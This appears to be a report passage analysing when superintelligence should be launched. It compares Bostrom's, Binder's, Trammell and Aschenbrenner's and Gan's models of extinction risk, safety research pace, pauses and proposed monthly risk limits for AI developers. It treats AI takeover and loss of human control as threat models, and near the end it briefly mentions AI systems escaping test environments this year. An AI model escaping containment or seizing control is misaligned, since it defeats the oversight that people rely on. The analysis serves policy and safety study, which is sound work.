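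Risk aversion in this model applies to years of life, so γ isn't comparable with the values of 2 or 3 that Jones uses for consumption. A life of x discounted, quality-adjusted years is worth x^(1−γ)/(1−γ). With γ at 0.26, a life twice as long is worth about 1.67 times as much. Bostrom takes the value of 0.26 from health economics research and says that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately.

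With γ at 0.26, people in the model refuse that coin flip, but only just. Without discounting, someone with 40 years left should accept a coin flip between dying today and living another 102 years. Many real people would turn that down too. If people are more cautious than the model assumes, the build-or-never result changes a good deal. The break-even risk for trading 40 years for a chance at 1,400 is 93% with γ at 0.26, 83% at 0.5 and only 30% at 0.9. At 1 or above, immediate death becomes infinitely bad and no risk is acceptable. We can't really infer how people would value hundreds of extra years from estimates based on lives of ordinary length.

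Even with all these refinements, the risk at launch in the model is high. In the last row of the table, it is about 21% whether today's risk is 50% or 80%, which is higher than the one-in-six risk in Russian roulette. If safety work removed half of the risk each year instead of a tenth, the risk at launch would be about 4%.

### The old, the sick and the poor

Different people should want very different launch dates. Under the timing rule, with safety progress of 10% a year, someone with a 10% chance of dying this year should favour a launch once the risk has fallen to about half. A healthy young adult with a 0.1% chance of dying should wait until the risk is around 0.3%, or until they are older. Bostrom adds that people whose lives are going badly have less to lose and more to gain, so the old, sick, poor and miserable should generally prefer an earlier date than the young and comfortable.

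Many moral philosophers think a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off, a view called prioritarianism. Bostrom argues that this view favours an earlier launch, although he doesn't calculate a date. In the timing rule, giving extra weight to people close to death works like raising the death rate. Suppose a tenth of the population has a 4% chance of dying each year, and the death rate for the whole population is 0.75%. Counting the interests of that tenth twice raises the launch threshold from about 6% to more than 8%.

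Bostrom argues that people in rich countries have more years left to live on average than people in poor countries, even though poor countries have younger populations. Life expectancy at birth can differ by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries, and the difference in age only partly offsets this gap.

It is less obvious that the old are worse off than the young, because an 80-year-old has few years left but has already had many. Bostrom imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 without treatment. There is only one dose, which would let one of them live to 50. The 10-year-old doesn't seem to have a stronger claim to it just because he has lived less. Bostrom concludes that we should compare either the years people have left or the total length of their lives, and he thinks both comparisons mostly favour an earlier launch, at least in wealthy countries.

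Bostrom considers one view that would justify delaying the launch significantly, which he calls the "full cup". On this view, it is bad to die before about 70 but not much better to live far beyond it. The old would have little to gain from superintelligence, while the young could lose decades of life. Bostrom suspects that people find this view plausible because old age today often means illness and loneliness. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that life is still worth a great deal at 80, but weak evidence about the value of living for centuries.

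A better objection to the argument from priority is that Bostrom works out who is worst off by asking how people would fare if nobody built superintelligence. If a launch fails, the children it kills end up with the least life. A five-year-old who dies in a failed launch has had far less life than an 80-year-old who dies while waiting for a safer one. Someone who gives priority to whoever actually ends up worst off, instead of whoever has the worst prospects, therefore has a strong reason to wait.

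### Killing 97% or risking everyone

In a footnote, Bostrom says that the probability of doom could also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies in the launch. One reader thought this footnote undermined the whole argument. Suppose that anyone who survives the launch lives 1,400 years. If only life expectancy counts, then, as with Jones's two 10% risks, a 97% chance that everyone dies is exactly as good as the certain death of 97% of people. Almost everyone would find the second option monstrous, even though it is arguably the better of the two, since about 250 million survivors could rebuild.

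Bostrom replied that the model shows only that launching raises life expectancy at risks of up to 97%, not that such a risk is acceptable, and he introduced the later models because this one ignores so much. He also said that killing a random part of the population might be wrong in a way that letting technology advance is not, even if the results were the same. Some people care about equal outcomes as well as equal chances, and the second deal leaves a few people with everything.

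The first part of the reply is fair, but the later models still treat a 20% chance that everyone dies much like the certain death of 20% of people. The second part is more convincing as a reason to condemn the massacre than to accept the gamble. A company that launches a system it believes has a 20% chance of killing everyone doesn't intend to kill anyone, but it is doing more than letting technology advance.

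### Would success really bring 1,400 years?

Bostrom assumes that medicine could give people these long lives with the help of a superintelligence, and nobody can test that yet. Ageing may be harder to reverse than he expects, and treatments that work may not reach everyone. Several readers pointed out that whoever controls a superintelligence might keep its benefits for themselves, or use it to make other people's lives worse than death.

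The break-even risk stays high even if 1,400-year lives are unlikely. If success has only a 10% chance of bringing them, and life expectancy otherwise stays the same, people can expect 176 years on average after a successful launch, and the break-even risk falls from 97% to 77%. But nearly all of that value comes from a one-in-ten chance of an enormous benefit, so risk aversion lowers the break-even risk further, to 56% with γ at 0.26 and lower still for a more cautious person.

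The size of the benefit has little effect on the timing unless the benefit is quite small. With Bostrom's death rate and safety progress of 10% a year, the launch threshold is 19% for lives of 1,400 years and still over 11% for lives of 100 years. It drops to between 6% and 7% if success adds only 20 years.

Progress without superintelligence would matter at least as much. If ordinary medicine or weaker AI cut the yearly death rate from 2.5% to 0.5%, the threshold would fall from 19% to about 4%. Bostrom accepts this. He imagines that we become confident that medicine will slow age-related decline by 90% within five years. It might then make sense to wait 50 years to launch, since most of us could expect to still be alive, and our risk of dying during those 50 years of safety research would be lower than our risk over ten years at today's rate.

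One critic complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely a breakthrough in longevity medicine is. His main results assume there won't be one, and he treats the possibility of one as a variation. This omission matters because the case for hurrying depends on superintelligence being the only treatment available in time. Bostrom told readers that better longevity medicine would be a good way to make waiting less harmful, but that technical progress has so far been slow.

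### Who counts as alive today?

The group of "people alive today" keeps changing. With the rising death rate from the earlier table and an initial risk of 20%, the best plan is to launch in seven years. By then there will be hundreds of millions of new children, whose interests will count as much as anyone else's. If the overall death rate is still about 0.75%, the people alive at that point should wait another two and a half years. If everyone keeps recalculating, the launch moves from year seven to about year eleven, when the risk has fallen to 6%.

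One reader worried that every generation would put off the launch for its own sake, but in this model the delay ends because the risk eventually becomes low enough for a young population too. However, Bostrom does warn that if the people in charge are always neither very old nor very sick, each new group may find its own reasons for delay.

The slipping date shows an odd feature of the person-affecting view. Today's planner gives these children no weight, even though she knows that they will exist and that a failed launch in seven years would kill them. She will have to give them full weight as soon as they are born.

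The most common criticism was that the argument depends almost entirely on this view. If only people now alive matter, and only superintelligence can save them from dying, it is unsurprising that they should take large risks to get it. One critic added that earlier generations could have used the same reasoning to stake everything on very slim chances of immortality, and that humanity might well have died out as a result.

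Bostrom answered that he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but that it could be one part of a more plausible position, so its implications are worth knowing. He also argued that governments behave more as if they cared only about their current citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live. That is probably true, but most people's views lie somewhere between the two. For example, a politician can spend very little on the distant future and still be horrified by a plan under which nobody has more children.

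The mathematician Olle Häggström is harsher in *Full speed ahead!*, where he calls the restriction to existing people a kind of "deniability clause". He says that if anyone is appalled by the conclusions, Bostrom can reply that they aren't his recommendations and that he was only working out what one view implies. Häggström thinks writers are responsible for which questions they study now and which they leave for later, especially if there may be no later chance to study them.

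Bostrom acknowledges the omission at the top of his post. He had planned to analyse the impersonal view as well but set it aside to keep the text from growing even longer, and he wrote that this work "might never get done". He also advised readers not to fixate on the specific numbers. But in the paper's conclusion he says, without any such qualification, that the right comparison for superintelligence is surgery. Häggström is right that a policymaker could easily remember the slogan and miss the caveat.

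Häggström also objects to measuring people's interests by the length and quality of their own lives. He says an ordinary person, if asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 she would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, is unlikely to answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. She is more likely to find the question absurd. He has no survey to support this, but he is an example himself. At 58, he is well above the world's median age and should, on Bostrom's figures, be more impatient than most.

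Bostrom considers that people care about one another, but he expects the effects to roughly cancel. Grandparents may want to wait for the sake of their grandchildren, while the young may want to hurry for the sake of their grandparents. When a reader said that people also want the world not to end, Bostrom replied that this belonged in the impersonal analysis he had set aside. That seems wrong, because a living person's wish for humanity to continue is one of her own interests and should count even if future people's interests do not.

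Even a modest wish for humanity to survive could lead people alive today to accept a much longer wait. Suppose that launching superintelligence now carries a 50% risk of extinction, that safety progress cuts this risk by 10% a year, and that people die at the rates Bostrom assumes. The best launch date for people alive today is then 9.4 years away, when the risk is 19%, and it gives them about 910 years of life on average. If they were willing to give up a tenth of those years for the sake of humanity's survival, they could wait almost 20 years and launch at a risk of about 6%.

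## What changes when future generations count?

Wanting humanity to survive can make living people willing to wait longer for superintelligence, but a calculation that includes this wish still counts only their own interests. The impersonal view also counts the people who might live after them, who could vastly outnumber everyone now alive. Counting future people has little effect on whether to build superintelligence eventually, but it can delay the best launch date by decades.

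### Ten million years for one percentage point

Bostrom (2003) begins *Astronomical Waste* with what seems to be an argument for extreme haste in settling space. He imagines that an advanced civilisation settles the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes ours and has about 10¹³ stars. If ten billion people lived around each star, the population would be 10²³. If each lived for a century, that would make 10²¹ lives a year, or more than ten trillion a second. Delaying settlement by one second would therefore lose more than a thousand times as many potential lives as there are people on Earth. If minds could run on computers, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives for each second of delay, because Bostrom estimates that one star could power 10⁴² operations a second and that a human brain performs at most about 10¹⁷.

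The same numbers show why haste would be a mistake. If the stars remain usable for a billion years, the whole future contains 10³⁰ lives, and a year's delay loses a billionth of them. Adding one percentage point of extinction risk loses 10²⁸ lives on average, as many as humanity would lose by waiting ten million years. Bostrom's figure is "over 10 million years", since galaxies last for billions. Only the length of the future matters in this comparison, because the size of the population cancels out. The answer would be the same if humanity never left Earth but survived for a billion years.

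A year's delay has to lower the extinction risk by about 0.75 percentage points to save as many living people as die during it. On the impersonal calculation, it has to lower the risk by only a ten-millionth of a percentage point to be worthwhile. The difference is so large because a person who dies during the delay misses all of the good future, while humanity misses only one year of it.

Bostrom noted this contrast in 2003. He wrote that someone who cares only about existing people should lean towards speed and weigh the chance that those people die of old age against the chance that a catastrophe kills them. He works through this trade-off in his 2026 paper.

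### The danger of waiting

Bostrom's calculation that a percentage point of safety justifies a delay of ten million years holds only if waiting adds no danger. Suppose that humanity has a 0.1% chance of extinction every year until it builds superintelligence. Waiting ten years would then lower its chance of survival by about one percentage point, so a percentage point of safety would justify a delay of about ten years instead of ten million.

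Binder's 2021 model is about this trade-off. Humanity's only goal in it is to reach a state in which an aligned superintelligence helps it to achieve its full potential. A misaligned one kills everyone. If b is the yearly background risk of extinction and developers launch after t years, the chance of success is

e^(−bt) × (1 − p).

Waiting one more year lowers the launch risk by s × p. It also brings a chance b that humanity dies out first, which matters only if the launch would have gone well, so the expected loss is b × (1 − p). The gain and the loss are equal, and developers should stop waiting, when

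p = b/(s + b).

With a background risk of 0.1% a year and safety progress of 10% a year, this is 0.001/0.101, or about 1%.

The timing rule for living people, p = (m₀ − m₁)/(s + m₀), has the same form as Binder's, but it uses the yearly chance of an individual's death instead of the yearly chance of extinction. Gan treats the two as a single condition. Binder's rule has no m₁ because Binder assumes that success is permanent and that whatever happens before it hardly matters by comparison. Leaving m₁ out would raise Bostrom's threshold only from 19% to 20%, so nearly all of the gap between 19% and 1% comes from replacing the risk of individual death with the risk of extinction. A person is much more likely to die next year than humanity is, and so has much more reason to hurry.

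If today's risk is 50%, Binder's rule gives a wait of about 38 years, compared with 9.4 years for living people under Bostrom's assumptions. Humanity's chance of success is 95% with the longer wait and 81% with the shorter one. But roughly half of the people now alive would die during those 38 years, if death rates rise as in the earlier sketch of an ageing population. The two views conflict most sharply here, because a delay that is plainly good for humanity would deprive billions of living people of their chance of a much longer life.

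If the background risk never falls, extinction is certain in the end, so Binder concludes that even on the impersonal view, humanity should launch superintelligence at some point, however dangerous it remains. If success cuts the yearly risk from 0.1% to 0.01%, as in the earlier example, humanity can expect to last 1,000 years without superintelligence and 10,000 years after a successful launch. Launching is therefore better than never building if the launch risk is below 90%. But someone who holds the impersonal view should still wait until that risk is about 1%.

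Binder also found that spreading a safety technique could increase the danger. A government that puts its own chance of destruction in a war at 1% a year would be ready to launch once the risk fell to about 9%. If the risk is 12% and somebody publishes a technique that cuts it to 8%, this government would launch, although humanity as a whole would do better to wait until it fell to 1%.

### How dangerous is the world without superintelligence?

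In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimates the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years from various causes. He gives about 1 in 10,000 for natural disasters such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war and 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics. His estimates for everything except AI add up to about 9%, or 0.09% a year, so Binder's 0.1% is a reasonable summary of them. Ord's estimates cover permanent collapse as well as extinction, and he warns that each could easily be three times too high or too low.

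| Danger while waiting | Yearly chance | Launch threshold if safety work removes 10% of the risk a year | Launch threshold if it removes 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural disasters (Ord) | 0.0001% | 0.001% | 0.01% |
| Nuclear war (Ord) | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Everything except AI (Ord) | 0.09% | 0.9% | 8% |
| A 50% chance of extinction per century | 0.7% | 6.5% | 41% |
| A living person's death (Bostrom) | 2.5% | 19% | 69% |

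Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, once said that we either make advanced AI go well or "wait for the asteroid to hit". On Ord's figures, asteroids and other natural disasters are a very poor reason to hurry, since they would justify a launch only once its risk had fallen to about one in 100,000. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) estimates that delaying superintelligence by a year would cut the AI risk by about 1% and add only 0.0001% of natural risk. It still concludes that delay is safer when nuclear war and climate change are included.

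Scott Alexander has given a more serious reason to hurry. He saw a more than 50% chance that, without AI, we end up "dead or careening towards Venezuela" within a century. If all of that were extinction, the launch threshold would be 6.5%, about the same as the threshold for living people at the actual death rate. But countries can recover from becoming like Venezuela. *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia*, which quotes both men, replies that regulating nuclear power probably slowed American growth for 45 years without any catastrophe. It also quotes Nora Belrose's worry that a government powerful enough to enforce a global ban might bring permanent tyranny. If she is right, waiting has a danger that Ord's list doesn't include, and b should be higher.

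Most of Ord's 9% comes from engineered pandemics and from technologies that do not exist yet. Today's yearly risk is therefore probably below the average for the century, which is a reason to be more patient now than later. The argument also assumes that superintelligence would prevent these catastrophes. If it only halved the yearly risk, the launch threshold would halve as well.

The last column of the table shows that the pace of safety work can matter as much as whose lives count. Someone who counts every future generation but expects research to remove only 1% of the risk each year should launch when the risk falls to about 8%. That is higher than the 6% risk living people should accept at the actual death rate if research removes 10% of the risk each year. But from a starting risk of 50%, she would have to wait about 180 years.

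### The case for speed

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, the economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) make the most detailed impersonal argument for speed. They object that earlier work treated halting technological progress as perfectly safe, although dangerous technologies already exist. Like Gan, they distinguish risk that builds up over time, such as from keeping nuclear weapons for another year, from risk that comes with progress, such as from running a new experiment.

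If risk depends only on how much time passes, faster progress along the same path is safer. Suppose existing technologies carry a 1% yearly risk of extinction until better ones remove it 50 years from now. Humanity then has a 61% chance of surviving those 50 years. If all technology advanced twice as fast, the dangerous period would last 25 years and the chance would be 78%. If the danger never fades, extinction is eventually certain at any speed, so faster progress doesn't lower the chance of long-term survival.

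Stopping is the worst choice in this case. In an earlier version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) imagine returning the world to its state in 1924. The world might be safer at first, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and after enough replays, one of those standoffs would presumably end in catastrophe.

Other risks accrue with progress itself. If each new technology carries a fixed risk, faster development brings the same risks sooner without adding to them. If doing several experiments at once makes each more dangerous, faster development increases the total risk. In the 2024 version, the yearly risk is proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power ζ. Doubling the speed halves the time each step takes, so the risk per step is multiplied by 2^(ζ−1). The risk per step is unchanged if ζ is 1, doubles if ζ is 2, and falls by 29% if ζ is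 0.5.

The 2025 version concludes that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". This result applies when all technologies advance together. Speeding up AI alone could bring its dangers forward without bringing forward the vaccines and safety methods that would help people survive them. A business blog, 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), therefore goes too far when it takes the result to mean that risk is "outrun" and that a pause merely increases exposure.

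In the model, faster growth also helps by making people richer, and richer people are willing to give up more consumption for safety, much as in Jones's work on AI and growth. The yearly risk can therefore rise at first and later fall, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. The risk falls fast enough for long-run survival to be possible only if risk aversion over consumption, γ, is above 1.

In the 2024 simulation, the yearly risk is 0.1% today and peaks in about 25 years. Humanity has a 65% chance of lasting survival, and jumping ten years ahead would raise that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points. Rushing ahead by ten years would therefore gain nothing if it added a one-off AI risk of just over 1%. Even if the model is right, it doesn't justify accepting the launch risks of 5 or 10% that many AI researchers expect, when waiting could reduce them.

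One commenter on the paper, in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth*, objected that if risk is low today and the peak ahead is very high, it might be better to stop before reaching it. The economists have a good answer to a permanent halt, since even a low yearly risk eventually kills everyone, but their answer to a temporary halt is weaker because the peak might become lower during the pause.

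Whether waiting would make AI safer depends on what improves safety. In Binder's model, safety improves with time, because alignment research continues while nobody launches superintelligence. In the economists' basic model, it improves only with better technology, so waiting achieves nothing. But they also give a counterexample, in which danger grows with technology while protective measures improve at a fixed pace. In that case, a modest increase in the speed of technology can make extinction certain where survival had been possible. AI safety probably needs both time and better technology, because researchers need time to study capable systems.

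Trammell and Aschenbrenner also assume that governments respond sensibly to danger, but acknowledge evidence that governments currently don't. In their model, wealth makes people safer largely by leading them to regulate risky technologies more strictly, so they don't oppose such regulation. They advise people worried about extinction to favour targeted measures over broad slowdowns. A delay that applied only to launching superintelligence might well count as a targeted measure.

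### Is the far future worth that much?

The main objections to the impersonal argument each change the acceptable risk differently. The table starts from safety progress of 10% a year and a background risk of 0.1% a year, which successfully building superintelligence cuts to 0.01%. The middle column compares building now with never building, and the last column gives the risk at which to stop waiting.

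| Assumption | Break-even risk | Launch threshold |
|---|---|---|
| All future generations count equally | 90% | 0.9% |
| Success leaves the background risk unchanged | 0% | Never launch |
| 1% discount rate | 8% | 0.8% |
| 1% discount rate, and each year after success is ten times as good | 91% | 9% |
| AI successors are worth half as much as success | Any risk | 1.8% |
| AI successors are as bad as success is good | 45% | 0.4% |
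| Only living people count | 97% | 6% |

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2022) that people who think extinction risk is high should not also think the future is astronomically valuable. If humanity faces a 20% risk of extinction every century forever, it can expect to survive four more centuries. Removing all of this century's risk would raise that to five. Lowering this century's risk by one percentage point would add about five years on average, compared with ten million years in Bostrom's calculation.

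The astronomical numbers hold only if the danger is temporary. According to an online *Summary* of his paper, Thorstad thinks the Kuznets curve is the best argument that it is. But he objects that Aschenbrenner's original model made consumption the source of danger, when new technology is a more plausible source. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say their newer model, in which technology raises the risk directly, answers this objection. It does, but the model still relies on governments to reduce the risk.

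Superintelligence itself might also end the danger, which would make Thorstad's argument much weaker. If it doesn't, longer survival can't be the reason for building it, and the break-even risk falls to zero unless superintelligence makes life better in the meantime. If life became twice as good, the break-even risk would be 50%, but with a lasting risk of 20% a century, the launch threshold would be only about 1%.

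A discount rate gives future lives less weight without assuming that anyone dies. At 1% a year, one death today counts as much as about 145 deaths in 500 years, which is why many philosophers reject discounting lives merely because they are later. As with living people, discounting can weaken or strengthen the case for launching. It lowers the break-even risk from 90% to 8% if superintelligence only makes humanity safer, but the launch threshold rises to 9% if success also makes each year ten times as good, through better lives or more of them.

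In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) point out that extinction risk is itself a reason to discount the future. A selfish person discounts for the chance of dying from any cause. A family with just enough children to replace its dead can ignore individual deaths, but children don't protect it against extinction, so it discounts at exactly the extinction rate. The paradox is that people who learn of a greater extinction risk become more impatient, and so less willing to pay to prevent it.

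This is plausible for a danger that returns every year, since someone saved from it now may die of it later. It applies much less to a single dangerous launch, because anyone who survives the launch no longer faces that danger. Binder's rule also already includes the background risk as b, so adding it to the discount rate would count it twice.

### Must we count people who may never exist?

Many people think it is good to make people happy but not to create happy people. If they are right, losing the 10³⁰ future lives in Bostrom's calculation is no loss to anyone, because those people would never exist. Bostrom noted in 2003 that almost any large decision changes which sperm fertilises which egg, so different choices lead to different future people. On a strict person-affecting view, such a decision therefore usually makes no future person better or worse off.

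If possible people don't count at all, the launch threshold returns to about 6% at the actual death rate, or 19% on Bostrom's assumptions. A compromise is to give equal weight to long lives for people now alive and to humanity's survival. The hazard in the timing rule is then roughly the average of 0.75% and 0.1%, which puts the threshold at about 4%.

This works only if she decides the weights in advance. If she thinks there is just a 1% chance that possible people count and then adds up lives, they still outweigh everyone alive by an enormous factor, and she is back at the earlier figure of about 1%. Some people will see that as a good reason not to add up lives this way. Whether small probabilities of enormous value should settle decisions is a separate problem. Bostrom's argument also assumes that a happy life counts for just as much however many other happy lives there are. He thinks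 the argument still holds if at least some important part of what is good adds up this way.

### Would AI successors carry on what matters?

Bostrom's 2003 definition of existential risk refers to the end of "Earth-originating intelligent life", not of human beings, and the lives in his larger estimate of those lost are simulated minds. By this measure, an AI that killed everyone and then built a flourishing civilisation of its own might preserve much of the future's value. The roboticist Hans Moravec welcomed the prospect of machine successors to humanity in *Mind Children* (1988).

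If the successors' civilisation is a fraction x as valuable as success, both the break-even risk and the launch threshold are divided by 1 − x. When x is one half, the launch threshold doubles from 0.9% to 1.8%. Someone who took the impersonal view would have to think the successors' civilisation about 95% as valuable as success to accept the 19% risk that is acceptable for living people in Bostrom's model.

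That requires a great deal of confidence in machines that do not exist yet. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) cites Bostrom's later warning about a "Disneyland with no children", a civilisation that keeps growing after competition has eliminated consciousness. If the successors felt nothing, x would be zero and the threshold would not change. If they suffered, x would be negative and the acceptable risk would fall. Even happy successors would make no difference on the person-affecting view, because eight billion people would still have died.

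## What would waiting buy, and what if rivals carry on?

Most of the launch dates calculated so far assume that safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year and that whoever is in charge is free to wait. Both assumptions are doubtful. Nobody knows how much risk a year of safety research removes, and a company that waits may only lose its place to a rival.

Amodei argued for slowing down in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to Gan, who cites it, Amodei thinks that slower progress could give researchers an extra year or two for alignment, testing and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), and that today's models make this research far more productive than it was a few years ago. In a November 2026 paper, Gan tries to work out how much a year of this research could improve safety.

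### A year of safety research

Gan's model covers the period from when one AI developer's systems can fully automate software engineering to when they outperform top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. The developer divides its computing power among customers, safety research and capability research, meaning work to make its systems more powerful. At full speed, customers get 45%, safety research 5% and capability research 50%, and the period lasts 18 months. In the model, a catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control, whether or not it kills everyone.

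At any moment the hazard rate is

(h + k × v) × e^(−S).

Running the current system for a month carries a danger h. Each unit of progress towards a stronger system carries a danger k, so this danger builds up faster when the speed of progress, v, is higher. Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, and both dangers halve each time S grows by 0.69.

Slowing down doesn't by itself make the developer safer, because the developer still takes the same number of steps and runs dangerous systems for more months. A complete pause removes the danger of new steps while it lasts, but the existing system keeps running. The extra time helps only if S grows.

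In Gan's main scenario, going at full speed leads to catastrophe with a probability of 75%, and three quarters of the danger comes in the last three months. A probability of 75% corresponds to a total hazard of 1.386, because 1 − e^(−1.386) is 0.75. A month's pause lowers the total if the knowledge it adds, multiplied by the hazard still to come, exceeds the hazard of running the current system for that month. At the start, a month of research adds about 0.086 to S, so a pause removes 0.086 × 1.386, or about 0.12, from the total hazard and adds only 0.002. After almost 16 months, a pause raises the total, because the current system is already very dangerous and less danger lies ahead.

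Gan therefore proposes that the developer spend a year using all of its computing power for safety research, without making its systems any stronger. Its computing power quadruples during that year, so it can then follow the original path with an eighth of its computers instead of half, and use the rest for safety research. It reaches every milestone exactly a year late. If safety research is at least 69% as productive as Gan assumes, this plan guarantees that the hazard never exceeds about 4.9% a month. The remaining risk of catastrophe is 8% at the 69% level and 2% at the productivity he assumes.

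Under this plan, customers get nothing for 30 months. Gan puts their loss at 13% of the value of five years of service. The share is small because five years of service at full speed are worth almost 14 times as much as the first two, which customers lose entirely. The model leaves out that a company with no sales for two and a half years would need somebody else to pay for its computers. If regulators could be sure that research is at least as productive as Gan assumes, another plan, with seven and a half months of learning, would lose customers only 4.1% of five-year value and again leave a risk of 8%.

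Gan doesn't count the 0.75% of people who would die of other causes during a year's delay. But if losing control of AI would usually kill everyone, cutting the risk from 75% to 8% would prevent far more deaths in expectation.

### Where the 8% comes from

The main inputs to this calculation are opinions that Gan took from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals that the AI Futures Project, a group of AI forecasters, published in August 2026. The group supposed, purely as an example, that a full-speed transition would take 18 months and carry a 75% risk of AI takeover, and that good regulation could lower the risk to about 40%.

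Gan worked backwards from these two percentages to calculate how productive safety research would have to be. He treated the regulation as a 12-month pause at the start. For that pause to cut the risk from 75% to 40%, each month of research would have to remove 8.3% of all later hazard. Because Gan assumed that a year's wait lowers the risk by 35 percentage points and then looked for better ways to use the year, his model can't be evidence that waiting works.

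A rate of 8.3% a month removes about 64% of the hazard in a year, much faster than the 10% a year in most of this report's earlier examples. Without any safety knowledge, the final system in the scenario would have a hazard about 57 times what the 4.9% ceiling allows, so research has to halve that hazard almost six times. With every computer working on safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the work takes at least 17 months. At 10% a year, the same work would take about 14 years.

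Gan allows only 30 months in total, because he assumes that a rival would catch up if the developer fell more than a year behind its original schedule. No plan can stay under the ceiling and meet the 30-month deadline if research is less than 57% as productive as he assumes. Between 57% and 69%, he can't say whether such a plan exists.

If safety research achieves nothing, some slowdowns make catastrophe more likely. Limiting capability research to 7.7% of computing power would raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because dangerous systems would run for longer. Making researchers use AI systems that are 21 months out of date would raise it by 16.8 points, because most of the extra time would come near the end.

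A reader who finds 75% far too high can still use the model, because Gan gets the same minimum productivity for full-speed risks of 25, 10 and 5% when the ceiling is lowered in proportion. A regulator who has to promise both safety and speed would therefore benefit more from evidence about how well safety research works than from a better estimate of the starting risk. Nobody has yet measured how well safety research works in a form the model could use.

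### One percent a month

The AI Futures Project would ideally like the government to limit risk directly. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the existential risk from each company's work, and the government might require each company to keep that risk below, say, 1% a month.

A limit of 1% a month still allows a large total risk. A company that ran that risk for 18 months would have about a 17% chance (1 − 0.99^18) of causing an existential catastrophe. With three such companies, the chance would be about 42%, close to the 40% that the group thinks regulation could achieve. If the limit also slowed development so that the transition took 30 months, the chance with three companies at the limit would be about 60%.

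Gan finds the same weakness in his own ceiling. A hazard of 4.9% a month for 30 months would produce a total risk of 77%, which is more than the 75% he started with. The risk in his plan is much lower only because the hazard stays well below the ceiling for most of that time. He points out that a cap on the total hazard would limit the total risk directly.

The group calls a risk of 1% a month "enormously high" and compares it with the limit for American aircraft, a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. Spread over the hours in a month, 1% is about 14,000 times that limit. The group chose the figure as an example of what the United States might manage alone while staying ahead of China, and thinks even 1% could be extremely difficult to achieve.

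Assessors would also have to estimate a probability that nobody knows how to measure, while the companies pressed them for a low answer. A hostile government could use their judgments to punish a company it disliked. The AI Futures Project therefore suggests starting with rules that auditors can check more easily:

- a temporary pause, with all computing power going to customers
- a minimum of 70% of computing power for customers and 25% for safety research
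- a ban on using AI systems less than nine months old to do AI research

Even the second rule would be hard to enforce, because auditors would struggle to tell safety research from capability research. The group therefore proposes making companies publish whatever they do with the 25%. A company that secretly used it to build stronger systems would then be making discoveries that its rivals could copy.

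Rules like these fix the length of the delay and leave the risk uncertain. A limit on risk fixes the risk instead, so the length of the delay depends on how productive research is. In Gan's scenario, holding the hazard at its ceiling delays development by 12 months if research is as productive as he assumes, 25 months if it is half as productive, and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. A government worried about a foreign rival might not be able to keep such an open-ended promise.

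### Pause early or late?

If developers lead a rival by only about a year, they have to decide when to use that time for a pause. Gan finds that a 12-month pause works best at the start, provided that what researchers learn from early systems still applies to later ones. With extra computing power for safety, the pause cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. He then supposes that, as systems improve, research becomes three times as productive and half of the early knowledge becomes obsolete. The best time to start the pause then moves to the ninth month, but starting in that month instead of immediately lowers the final risk only from 30% to 27%.

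Bostrom recommends a late pause, which he describes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He thinks safety researchers make only moderate progress until they have the system they need to make safe. Once they have it, they can examine it directly and use it to help, so the risk should fall very quickly for some weeks or months and fairly quickly for about another year. Progress then slows as the easy problems run out, so in most of his scenarios the best pause lasts between a few months and a few years. He also finds that speeding up development beforehand can be worthwhile, to reach this productive period sooner.

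In an invented example, the finished system carries a 30% risk of extinction. Researchers halve this within three months, halve it again over the next year, and then remove only 10% of the remaining risk each year. With the death rate Bostrom assumes, the timing rule for people alive today sets the launch at 15 months, when the risk is 7.5%. With the actual death rate, the launch moves to a little over three years, when the risk is 6%. In both cases, most of the reduction in risk comes in the first 15 months.

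The late pause has a serious weakness, because developers have to keep an extremely dangerous system while they study it. At the end of Gan's full-speed scenario, the hazard is 1.2 a month, half of it from running the current system. A developer that stopped advancing then and spent a month on research would still face a catastrophe risk of more than 40% that month. Bostrom has in mind a system that nobody has deployed yet, which should be less dangerous than one in general use. But this year's escapes from test environments make it hard to assume that an undeployed system would be harmless.

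The AI Futures Project also expects time to be more valuable late in development, when AI systems can do much of the safety work. But its members worry that a government planning to wait for the right moment might change its mind, or might not agree that the moment had come until it had passed. They are confident that serious limits should begin by the time AI can fully automate software engineering, which their median forecasts place between 2027 and 2030. They disagree about whether to start serious limits now, but all want to try milder ones immediately.

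That seems sensible, since an early trial uses up little of the lead. The case for a long early pause is weaker unless researchers can show that lessons from today's systems apply to much stronger ones.

### Letting tests decide

Bostrom also models a more realistic case of the option value of waiting, in which a developer tests the finished system during the pause and uses the results to decide when to launch.

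At the start, the developer thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99%, an average of 50%. Safety work lowers the risk over time, and the developer runs a test each time the risk has fallen by another fifth. A system with risk r fails the test with probability r. If we ignore the improvement between tests, one pass lowers the average estimate from 50% to about 20%, and one failure raises it to about 80%.

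These tests are good at identifying terrible systems but bad at comparing tolerable ones. A system with a 10% risk has a 59% chance of passing five tests in a row, and one with a 20% risk has a 33% chance. A developer who wanted to launch at 10% but not at 20% would need many more than five tests. In Bostrom's model, the best policy is usually to launch within a year or two if the system was fairly safe to begin with, and to wait longer if it wasn't.

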